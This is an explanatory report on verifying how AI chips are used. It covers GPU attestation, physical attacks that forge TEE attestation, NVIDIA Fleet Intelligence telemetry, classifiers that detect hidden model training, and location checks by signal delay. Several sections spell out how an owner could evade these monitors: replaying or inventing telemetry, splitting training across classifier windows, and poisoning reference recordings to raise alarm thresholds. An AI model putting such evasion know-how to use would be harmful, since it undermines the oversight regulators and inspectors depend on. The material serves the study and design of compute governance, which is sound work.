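Training is harder to speed up in this way. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–13% loss to encrypting that traffic. Large training runs also span many servers, and they tested only one. If a regulator required confidential mode for training, owners would probably object more to this loss than to the few percent lost in serving.

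### AMD's and Google's accelerators

Less is public about comparable protection on other companies' chips. AMD supplies one of the two CPU TEEs that NVIDIA's design can use, and its SEV-TIO extension lets a trusted device access a confidential virtual machine's memory directly. For its Instinct MI350 accelerators, AMD advertises secure boot, firmware attestation and encrypted links between GPUs. These features could let a verifier confirm that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. They would not protect a customer's data from the host unless the accelerator also blocked the host from its memory, as the H100's firewall does.

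In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs on its own accelerators, called TPUs. A user's device checks the service by remote attestation before sending it personal data. The purpose is similar to that of NVIDIA's confidential mode, but Google designs the chips, runs most of the servers that contain them and operates the service. An inspector checking a Google data centre would therefore rely on evidence from the company under inspection. The manufacturer and owner of an NVIDIA chip are usually different companies, which makes it harder for the owner to arrange false evidence.

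### A host can withhold a report

A compromised host cannot forge a GPU's report, because it has no access to the attestation key. But the report leaves the GPU through the driver and reaches the verifier through the host's network, so the host can refuse to request or forward it. NVIDIA is working on out-of-band attestation, which bypasses the host's operating system. That helps against an intruder, but it helps less against an owner, who normally controls the management network too.

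If a cloud customer doesn't receive a report, it can withhold the key that decrypts the model or the data. The customer's job then never starts, so the host gains nothing by not sending the report. An inspector has no such leverage over an owner who already has the model, the data and the chips. The owner can leave confidential mode off and train without sending anyone a report. The inspector would need a rule that treats a missing report as a violation, or a way to make the chip stop working without regular approval.

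The rule would also have to set a reporting schedule. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts, so weeks could pass between reports in normal use. If the inspector required more frequent reports, an NRAS outage could stop every GPU that depends on it from reporting.

### Two GPUs with the same report

Even a valid, on-time report doesn't show what the GPU is doing. Suppose an inspector checks two Blackwell GPUs in the same data centre. GPU A is running a customer-service chatbot, which the rules permit, while GPU B is training a model that the rules forbid. Both have completed the boot sequence described above. The version numbers below come from a sample verdict that Intel published.

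| Entry in the verdict | GPU A: permitted chatbot | GPU B: forbidden training |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Genuine, with its own serial identity | Genuine, with its own serial identity |
| Certificates | Valid, not revoked | Valid, not revoked |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | 590.48.01 |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| Firmware measurements | Match | Match |
| Secure boot | On | On |
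| Debugging | Disabled | Disabled |
| Inspector's nonce | Matches | Matches |
| Program, model or data | No such entry | No such entry |

The inspector receives accurate reports from both GPUs, and the reports differ only in the GPUs' identities. The full list of entries in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has no field for the workload. Better signatures or more frequent reports would not help the inspector distinguish their workloads, which are what the rule concerns, because the reports cover firmware.

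To tell them apart, the inspector would also need measurements of:

- **The software in the virtual machine.** The CPU's TEE can measure the virtual machine's starting image, including the GPU driver. This is useful only if the image restricts what can run later. An image that includes a general programming environment would pass the check and could then run either job.
- **The job.** A trusted program in the virtual machine could hash the training code, the settings, the data and the model's starting weights before sending the work to the GPU. The owner could give the inspector the hashes without revealing the contents.
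- **The amount of computation.** A rule may permit small training runs and forbid large ones, in which case the inspector needs a trustworthy count of operations. The GPU's report contains no such count.
- **The other GPUs involved.** A thousand GPUs could each appear to run a small job while working together on one large model.

A hash identifies a job only if the inspector already knows what that job does. Changing one line of the training code produces a new hash, and the inspector would have to examine the new version or reject it. This is manageable for a company that serves the same model for months, but much harder for a research group that edits its code every day.

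In confidential mode, all work reaches the GPU through the driver in one virtual machine, and starting a new session requires a reset that wipes the GPU's memory. A trusted program in that virtual machine could therefore record every job and, if its session was never interrupted, show that nobody else had used the GPU.

The inspector would have to approve this program, and the owner would have to agree to run it on every GPU. It would also run on the owner's CPU, protected by a TEE, but anyone with access to the server can unplug the TEE's memory modules.

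## What attestation loses when the attacker has physical access

A TEE on a server's main processor keeps its code and data in ordinary memory modules, which plug into the mainboard. The processor encrypts the code and data it stores there. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on this encrypted memory: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three involve attaching a device to the server, and each can defeat attestation as well as secrecy.

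### Why servers use weaker memory encryption

Intel's first TEEs ran on PC processors and protected only a small part of memory. Their encryption mixed in a value that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time the processor stored it. The processor also checked whether anyone had altered the data (integrity protection) or replaced it with an old copy (replay protection).

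Cloud customers wanted to protect whole virtual machines, which need far more memory. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, the server version aimed to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Applying the stronger protection to that much memory would have slowed servers considerably, so Intel gave it up. The processor now calculates

C = E(K, A, P)

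where P is the data, A is its physical address, K is a secret key, E is the encryption function and C is the ciphertext, the encrypted form that goes to memory. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. AMD's server processors have the same weakness.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address. The ciphertexts below are made up.

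| Write | Data | Ciphertext on a server | Ciphertext with a changing value mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 8F | 8F |
| 2 | no | 21 | C4 |
| 3 | yes | 8F | 5B |

An observer who sees the server's ciphertexts can tell that the first and third writes are identical, so learning the contents of the first also reveals the third. In a 2025 technical paper, Intel compares the method to a codebook and acknowledges that an observer can build a dictionary for each address.

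A remote intruder gains little from this, because the processor controls what software can read. Host software that tries to read a TDX virtual machine's memory receives a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. AMD added a similar feature to its Zen 5 processors after software attacks exploited repeated ciphertexts. These controls have no effect on the connection between processor and memory, which a physical attacker can observe. The encryption still protects against someone who steals a memory module, since the thief sees each ciphertext only once.

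Intel's paper sets out what its processors protect against. The integrity mode is an option on some of them.

| Protection | Against software | Against physical attacks, standard mode | Against physical attacks, integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting replayed data | Yes | No | No |

### What the three attacks cost and broke

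Before 2025, TEE projects often argued that attacks on the memory bus needed a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang and colleagues trace a cost estimate of about $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. That attack used the pattern of memory addresses to infer what a TEE was doing. The TEE.fail team built its equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

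| Attack | What the attacker needed | Equipment cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | A server with DDR4 memory, for under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | Attestation for Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM | Brief access to a server with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | A server with DDR5 memory, for about 15 minutes, and control of its kernel | Under $1,000 | Attestation for SGX and TDX; secrecy on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |

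TEE.fail extended the problem to current machines by attacking DDR5, the newer generation of server memory. The attack requires control of the kernel, which an owner already has.

In the most damaging result, Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign any report on any computer, without a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier that compared the measurements with an approved list would have rejected that report, but the attacker could just as easily have copied the approved values into it.

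The team recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though the feature that hides ciphertexts from software was available. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that on AMD machines with DDR4 memory, Battering RAM let them forge attestation reports on fully updated systems and plant lasting backdoors in virtual machines.

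Replacing the stolen attestation keys would not solve the problem, because an attacker can also take secrets directly from a running program. Chuang and colleagues did this with Secret Network, a blockchain service whose participating computers share one master key. The team obtained the master key without using an Intel attestation key.

Attackers can sometimes steal attestation keys without opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which a processor derives the key that signs its attestation reports. Only keeping strangers away from the hardware would not stop this attack.

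### Why the problem reached GPUs

Nobody extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU's signed report remained genuine, but a customer could no longer be sure it came from the GPU doing the customer's work.

*C8s* (2026), a design for running protected cloud applications, identifies the CPU as the trust anchor for attestation because the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE in confidential mode. The customer relies on attested software in the confidential virtual machine to pass on a report from the GPU attached to that machine. The report identifies the GPU, but it is not tied to a particular virtual machine, as Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

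A forged CPU report breaks this connection. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation for two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, while running both without any TEE. An attacker could do this without owning a GPU.

To show an inspector what an owner's GPUs are computing, a trusted program in the CPU's TEE could record every job. But an owner with a stolen Intel key could sign a record of permitted jobs that never ran. Attestation schemes such as *PAL*M*, which use a TDX report to certify properties of an AI model, depend on Intel's key in the same way.

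Newer designs connect the CPU's and GPU's reports more closely. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's report inside the data that the CPU signs, so a host cannot swap in another GPU's report afterward. This helps against a remote intruder who controls the host's software, but it does not fix the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, because anyone who has stolen the CPU's signing key can sign data containing any GPU's report.

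TDISP, the device-checking standard that Blackwell's hardware supports, has a similar limit. The virtual machine checks the device, but an outside verifier learns the result through the CPU's attestation. A binding that survives the theft of a CPU key would need another route to the GPU. For example, the customer could encrypt the job directly for a key that never leaves the GPU. NVIDIA's current design instead gives the session keys to the driver in the CPU's virtual machine.

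A physical attacker could also read the unencrypted NVLink traffic between GPUs in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, as a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms. The reply adds that suitable equipment may be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. That may be true for now, but people made similar arguments about memory buses before the TEE.fail team built its equipment.

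### Whether the vendors promised to stop physical attacks

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to the company's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope. Intel also declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and points to its 2021 paper describing the limits of its server encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any mitigation because AMD also considers such attacks out of scope. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, but the TEE.fail attack had just defeated TDX, among other protections.

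Intel's and AMD's technical documents support their position, but the industry's advertising often does not. Goodin found that NVIDIA had claimed to protect customers against "anyone with physical access to the servers". He also found misleading or incomplete statements from several well-known companies that use TEEs, and counted more than a dozen other organisations that had made similar statements.

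Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join from anywhere with a valid attestation, so strangers run the hardware. One of the team's targets was BuilderNet, which uses TDX to protect transactions worth millions of dollars a month. Working on a separate copy, the team showed that a dishonest operator could obtain the system's secrets and profit from other people's pending transactions without detection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to address.

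The two sides largely agree on what the hardware can do but disagree on what people should be able to expect of it. The exclusion of physical attacks removes most of the value of the CPU's attestation for an inspector checking an uncooperative owner.

### Lists of approved processors

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix existing processors, so the affected networks have restricted which machines they accept. According to the Ritual engineer's survey, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls on who could join or added them. Secret Network stopped accepting new machines after WireTap and kept a list of known ones. It later let machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without individual approval.

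Such lists work because each server processor has a unique identity, and the manufacturer's certificates tie the processor's attestation key to it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that any organisation could sign certificates for its own processors:

1. The organisation reads the identity of each processor it owns from signed manufacturer data and issues a certificate for it.
2. A verifier checks the machine's attestation in the usual way.
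3. The verifier compares the processor's identity in the attestation with the one in the organisation's certificate and rejects the machine if they differ.
4. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects an attack, it revokes the certificate itself, without waiting for the manufacturer.

An attacker who steals a key from a server at home cannot pass the third step, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a processor that is not on the list. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX.

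Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, so issuers should keep validity periods short, but Intel's tool defaults to five years. When a machine changes hands, a factory reset gives it a new identity, which makes the old endorsements useless.

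AMD lets registered cloud companies have their machines sign reports with a key specific to the company. Sakurai notes that AMD does not appear to offer this to other organisations.

An endorsement depends on the endorser's physical security. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. KU Leuven, the university where part of the Battering RAM team works, warns that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace. If the owner is the suspect, the suspect can open every machine on the list.

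A list of processors would still help an inspector, because forged reports carry the identity of the processor whose key the owner stole. An inspector who registers every processor and looks for duplicates can stop the owner from using one stolen key to forge reports for a whole data centre, so the owner would have to attack each server separately. But at 15 minutes each, attacking 1,000 servers would take about 250 hours, which a determined company or state could easily manage.

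### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

A verifier may not know which processors a cloud company owns, or may want evidence of where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking the TEE to a TPM in the same data centre. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the TEE attests to the key the TPM signs with. Together, these show that the TEE runs on the cloud company's equipment. Sakurai objects that the method inherits the TPM's vulnerabilities and is slower, since a signed TPM report takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds.

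The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, is building a public register that matches processors to locations. Its plan has three levels: visits to identify the hardware, a TPM link like the one above, and continuous monitoring. The Ritual engineer found only the first in operation and doubted that it could scale, because someone has to verify each processor. Witnesses independent of the owner are still useful to an inspector, who cannot rely on the owner's signature. A visit only shows where a machine was that day, so the inspector would also need seals, cameras or repeated visits to know that nobody opened it afterwards.

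The large cloud companies differ in what they can prove. The same survey reports that:

- Microsoft signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in Azure, but customers cannot fully check the Microsoft software underneath it.
- Google provided no such signature for ordinary confidential virtual machines. Someone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and obtain a TDX report that looked the same as one from Google. The company was reportedly working on a way to connect reports to its own machines.
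- Amazon signs attestations for its Nitro system, but Nitro does not encrypt memory and so offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access.

A cloud company can provide a valid signature while secretly cooperating with a government. According to the survey, American authorities can demand records and forbid a company from telling its customers. Signal-delay measurements can set an upper bound on how far away a machine is without relying on the operator's word, but they cannot show whether someone has opened the machine.

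### Stronger memory encryption

A better processor could remove the weakness, so that customers wouldn't have to rely on the building's physical security. Intel's integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, is a partial step. It stores a 28-bit check value with every 64 bytes of memory, so a random alteration has about a 1 in 268 million chance of going undetected. Intel says the mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which make the processor use the wrong memory.

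The mode does not detect replay, because old data still matches its old check value. It also does not hide repeated ciphertexts, the weakness that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit. And it takes space from memory error-correcting codes, which makes the server less reliable.

Programmers can hide repetition by adding a changing value to sensitive data before the processor encrypts it. TEE.fail suggests a 64-bit counter for every 64 bits of data, which would double the memory that data needs. Intel cautions that adding a random value just once would only enlarge the attacker's dictionary, so the value has to change with every write.

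A general solution needs new hardware. Intel told the TEE.fail team that a microcode update, which changes a processor's low-level instructions, cannot alter the encryption circuit. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of running servers. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, and notes that Intel has discontinued the PC version of SGX, which resisted such attacks.

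Designers can also make the memory harder to reach, as NVIDIA does by keeping the H100's memory inside the chip package. A tamper-responding enclosure could protect a whole board by erasing the keys when someone opens it.

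## Collecting GPU telemetry: NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

Until tougher hardware reaches data centres, anyone monitoring GPUs has to use data from existing machines. NVIDIA collects such data through Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors GPUs in its customers' data centres. Most of the data is telemetry, such as power draw, utilisation and error counts. The GPU signs only a small part of what the service receives, and the host supplies the rest unsigned.

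### How the service works

The customer installs a program called the agent on each server, and can remove it with a single command, as NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* shows. The agent's source code is public. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent monitors the GPUs' power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory use and error codes, and the server's processor, disks, network traffic, drivers and containers. It also gathers data on the NVLink connections between GPUs.

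Sensors and counters on the GPU record these figures, the driver reads them, and NVIDIA's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), collects them for the agent. The agent sends them to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer can view them on a dashboard and receive alerts about faults or idle GPUs.

For integrity checks, the agent requests a signed attestation report from the GPU once a day, or whenever the customer asks, and forwards it to NRAS, NVIDIA's online verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. According to NVIDIA, these checks are available on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, although Hopper GPUs can sign reports for confidential computing. A customer with only H100s therefore sends NVIDIA no data signed by a GPU. The checks also require confidential mode to be off.

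### What the GPU signs and what the host reports

| Data | Who vouches for it | What a remote intruder could do | What a dishonest owner could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's identity | GPU, by signature | Block the report | Block the report, or forward it from a GPU moved to another site |
| Firmware measurements and security settings | GPU, by signature | Block the report | Block the report, or run a forbidden job on approved firmware |
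| Power, temperature, clocks, utilisation, memory use | Host | Send any values, for example to hide cryptocurrency mining | Send any values, for example to hide a training run |
| Errors and NVLink data | Host | Hide errors that the attack causes | Invent faults to explain missing data |
| Drivers, containers, processor and network activity | Host | Hide the intruder's own programs and traffic | List permitted software while running something else |
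| Site where the customer enrolled the server | Customer | Change the host's settings | Enrol the server under the wrong site |

The first two rows assume that NVIDIA's service chooses a new nonce for each check.

An owner who is secretly training a model on Blackwell GPUs could edit the agent to send figures recorded while the same GPUs were running a chatbot. Keeping the agent's code secret would not stop the owner from sending false figures, because the owner also controls the driver that supplies them. The integrity check would still pass, since the GPU's firmware is genuine and the check does not cover the agent, so the dashboard would show a pass next to false power readings.

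*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) warns of this kind of replay and adds that an operator could also make up readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that a host with enough privileges can also reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters.

A remote intruder who controls the host can falsify the same figures, but the owner can compare them with the building's electricity meter. An inspector would need a meter that the owner cannot alter.

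Missing data is hard to interpret too. According to *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), gaps in DCGM's data can result from driver resets, faulty monitoring software or a GPU that the server can no longer detect. The monitoring software may keep reporting on a server's other GPUs after one disappears, and operators can mistake the gap for poor data quality. An owner who deletes an hour of incriminating data could therefore plausibly blame the gap on a fault.

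### From optional tool to requirement

NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025 as optional software to help data centres run efficiently. The same month, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a GPU's location from communication delays. The service became generally available in May 2026, at no charge. By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* attributes this report to Bloomberg and notes that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

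On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips. The verification is for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that NVIDIA would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

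NVIDIA disclosed no penalties for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company gave no timetable and did not explain how the location checks would work.

Smugglers are unlikely to enrol their chips, so the service is more useful for finding gaps in a legitimate buyer's inventory. If NVIDIA sold a company 1,000 Blackwell GPUs and only 800 returned valid signed reports, NVIDIA would know which 200 to ask about. With Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, the company could invent the 200 missing entries, because the service cannot attest those chips. It cannot attest A100s either. This matters because smugglers have often traded in older chips. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by C4ADS, a research non-profit,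 that traced A100s and H100s along smuggling routes in the region.

NVIDIA says that the agent is read-only and cannot change how a GPU operates. It also says that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that the company argued against kill switches in August 2025, saying that hackers could exploit them. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which the company denies. Anyone can check the claim about the agent by reading its code, but the claim about the chips is harder to check because their firmware is not public.

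### Telling training from inference

A regulator might want to know whether a GPU is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Inference consists of forward passes, in which data moves through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the weights. These extra stages affect the GPU's power draw and memory use, and researchers have tried to detect them in three ways.

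In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that NVIDIA's drivers already provide, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use. They recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included model training, chatbots, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

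Gargiulo and Kulp bypassed the host by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, at 10 million readings a second. They tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training. Memory speed probably limits this stage, so the GPU draws less power during it.

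*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how to detect training with a single power meter for a whole data centre. In a large training run, the GPUs alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. The paper finds that two readings a second are enough to track this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. However, it tests the method only on simulated data, and the method would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

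| Study | Signal | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU figures, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% of training detected | At least 27% detected in five minutes, 87% over a day |

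A highly accurate classifier can still produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the 30-second periods without training. At that rate, a regulator who checked 1,000 GPUs doing permitted work would get about 31 false alarms each time. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

GPU performance counters offer more detail because they record how the chip's circuits behave during each small program it runs. But Rahman and Tajdari report that jobs take 13 to 54 times as long when WAVE, a system that identifies types of inference, reads 24 of these counters. NVIDIA also disables the counters in confidential mode.

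### When the owner disguises the work

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 types of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. In the last round, the attacker knew exactly how the classifier worked. The classifier classified periods of at least five seconds, so one attack placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two periods, filling less than half of each. Another ran a copy of the classifier and switched to other work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30%. Such attacks evaded the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected every disguise it had seen, but still missed many new ones designed by an attacker with inside knowledge.

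Training spread across several GPUs was easier to detect, with at least 99.6% caught, partly because the traffic between GPUs was also a sign of training. This matters for regulation because large models need many GPUs.

In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the hardest disguise to detect mixed long periods of inference with brief training of a small set of added weights. They added a rule to detect the short dip in power during the optimizer update. The four disguises they tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In the data-centre simulation, the best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It did not slow the GPUs down, but in small-scale experiments the model needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. An owner who accepts slower training or extra computation may still escape detection.

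An inspector can check whether a GPU is doing the work its owner declared, rather than look for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200's current during inference and while idle, then flagged anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the periods containing hidden training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson tested only one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

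The monitor's weak point is its set of reference recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of one group of 340 reference recordings, all of permitted work, would exceed it. Adding 18 recordings of training made training just over 5% of the group (18 of 358), which raised the threshold into the range of the training scores. The monitor then missed all of the hidden run that most resembled permitted work, and false alarms did not increase. An inspector therefore has to make sure that the owner runs no training while the reference recordings are being made.

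### Estimating how much computation ran

Some rules limit the amount of computation, which power readings measure poorly. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner can change. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates the most hidden work that an energy reading would allow:

H = ((a − b) × D + S) / c

Here H is the number of hidden operations and D is the number declared. a and b are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, c is the least energy a hidden operation uses, and S is the uncertainty about other energy use, such as cooling. For example, if an owner declares 100 operations that could use 2 to 3 joules each, other energy use is uncertain by 20 joules, and a hidden operation uses at least 2 joules, then H = (1 × 100 + 20) / 2 = 60.

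The time available on the chip sets a second limit. Based on measurements from A100 GPUs, a power reading could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity was measured in the declared number format, and hidden work can use a faster one. An actual schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. If the inspector could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

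### Protecting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on genuine readings. A cloud company that controls the host can trust them when it suspects a customer renting a virtual machine. If the company itself is the suspect, they say three protections are needed:

- The monitor must read the GPU's figures by a route that the owner cannot alter.
- The hardware must sign the figures with a nonce, so that the owner cannot replace or replay them.
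- Secure boot and attestation must protect the monitoring software, including the classifier.

Fleet Intelligence signs firmware measurements but not usage figures, so it does not meet the second requirement.

An external probe avoids the need to trust the GPU's own figures, but Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that it requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Monfared and colleagues propose a method for cases where neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. A remote verifier sends the GPU calculations and times the answers, which take longer if the GPU is busy with other work. They present the timings as clues to how heavily a GPU is in use, not as proof. The calculations also use power and computing time.

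### Privacy and trade secrets

The signals that reveal training can also reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that programs sharing a machine with a model have recovered details of its design from ordinary power and energy counters. Even simple utilisation figures can show how much spare capacity a cloud company has. NVIDIA receives these figures through Fleet Intelligence and also runs its own cloud service.

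Rahman and Tajdari correctly reply that their nine figures give no access to a model's weights, training data or code, but the attacks inferred secrets from physical effects without such access. A better argument is that a monitor can work with much less data than the probe collected. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, and the simulated data-centre meter needed only two readings a second for the whole site. Less frequent readings should reveal less about a model's design, though researchers would need to test this. A protected monitor could also classify the work on site and send out only the result.

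NVIDIA responds that customers install the agent themselves and can inspect the data it collects. This was more reassuring when customers could also decline to use the agent, a choice that neoclouds outside the United States are losing.

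## Verifying where a chip is: signal delay and the Chip Security Act

A trusted server can check that a chip is where the customer enrolled it by timing a signal. If the chip responds to the server's request within a few milliseconds, it must be fairly close, because no signal travels faster than light. An owner who gives a false address still cannot make a distant chip respond sooner. The Chip Security Act, a bill close to passage in the US Congress, lists this method among the ways to check that exported AI chips have not reached China.

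### How a reply time limits distance

The trusted server is called a landmark. Its exchange with the chip is a short form of attestation:

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. It calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

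If the round trip took time t and c is the speed of light, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ ct / 2

The 2 is there because the signal travels both ways. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of reply time allows at most 150 km of distance. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 100 km.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

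| Reply time | Greatest distance in a vacuum | Greatest distance in fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | 800 km | No |
| 16 ms | 2,400 km | 1,600 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only over a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

An owner can delay the chip's reply, but this only widens the circle of places where the chip could be. If the owner in the example added 22 milliseconds, the landmark could no longer rule out Shenzhen, and a chip that would have passed the check would look suspicious instead. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that a slowed reply could leave the whole globe as the possible location, which would itself suggest tampering.

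Timing also exposes relay attacks. A computer in Singapore could forward the landmark's nonce to a chip in Shenzhen, but the detour would add at least 17 milliseconds to the response time the landmark measures.

Satellite positioning is far more precise than signal delay, to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But the chip would have to report its own position, and the signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that equipment costing around $200 can fake GPS signals. It rejects positioning by nearby mobile masts and wifi routers for similar reasons and recommends signal delay, which is harder to fake.

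### Using several landmarks

A reply to one landmark places the chip within a circle, and a reply to a second can narrow the area. Suppose a landmark in Bangkok gets a reply from the same chip in 14 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 2,100 km of Bangkok. That rules out Jakarta, which is inside the Singapore circle but about 2,300 km from Bangkok. Kuala Lumpur is inside both circles, so the chip could still be there.

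Each landmark should also measure more than once. Internet congestion can slow a message but cannot make it beat the physical limit, so the shortest time gives the tightest valid bound. A later implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based partly on interviews with seven professors, suggests around 20 measurements per landmark.

Even the shortest time usually overstates the distance, because cables do not run straight and routers add delay. Under the plan, the landmarks therefore time messages to one another over known distances. A curve drawn from these results gives, for each reply time, a distance that about 95% of the measured pairs do not exceed. The resulting circles are much smaller than those calculated from the speed of light.

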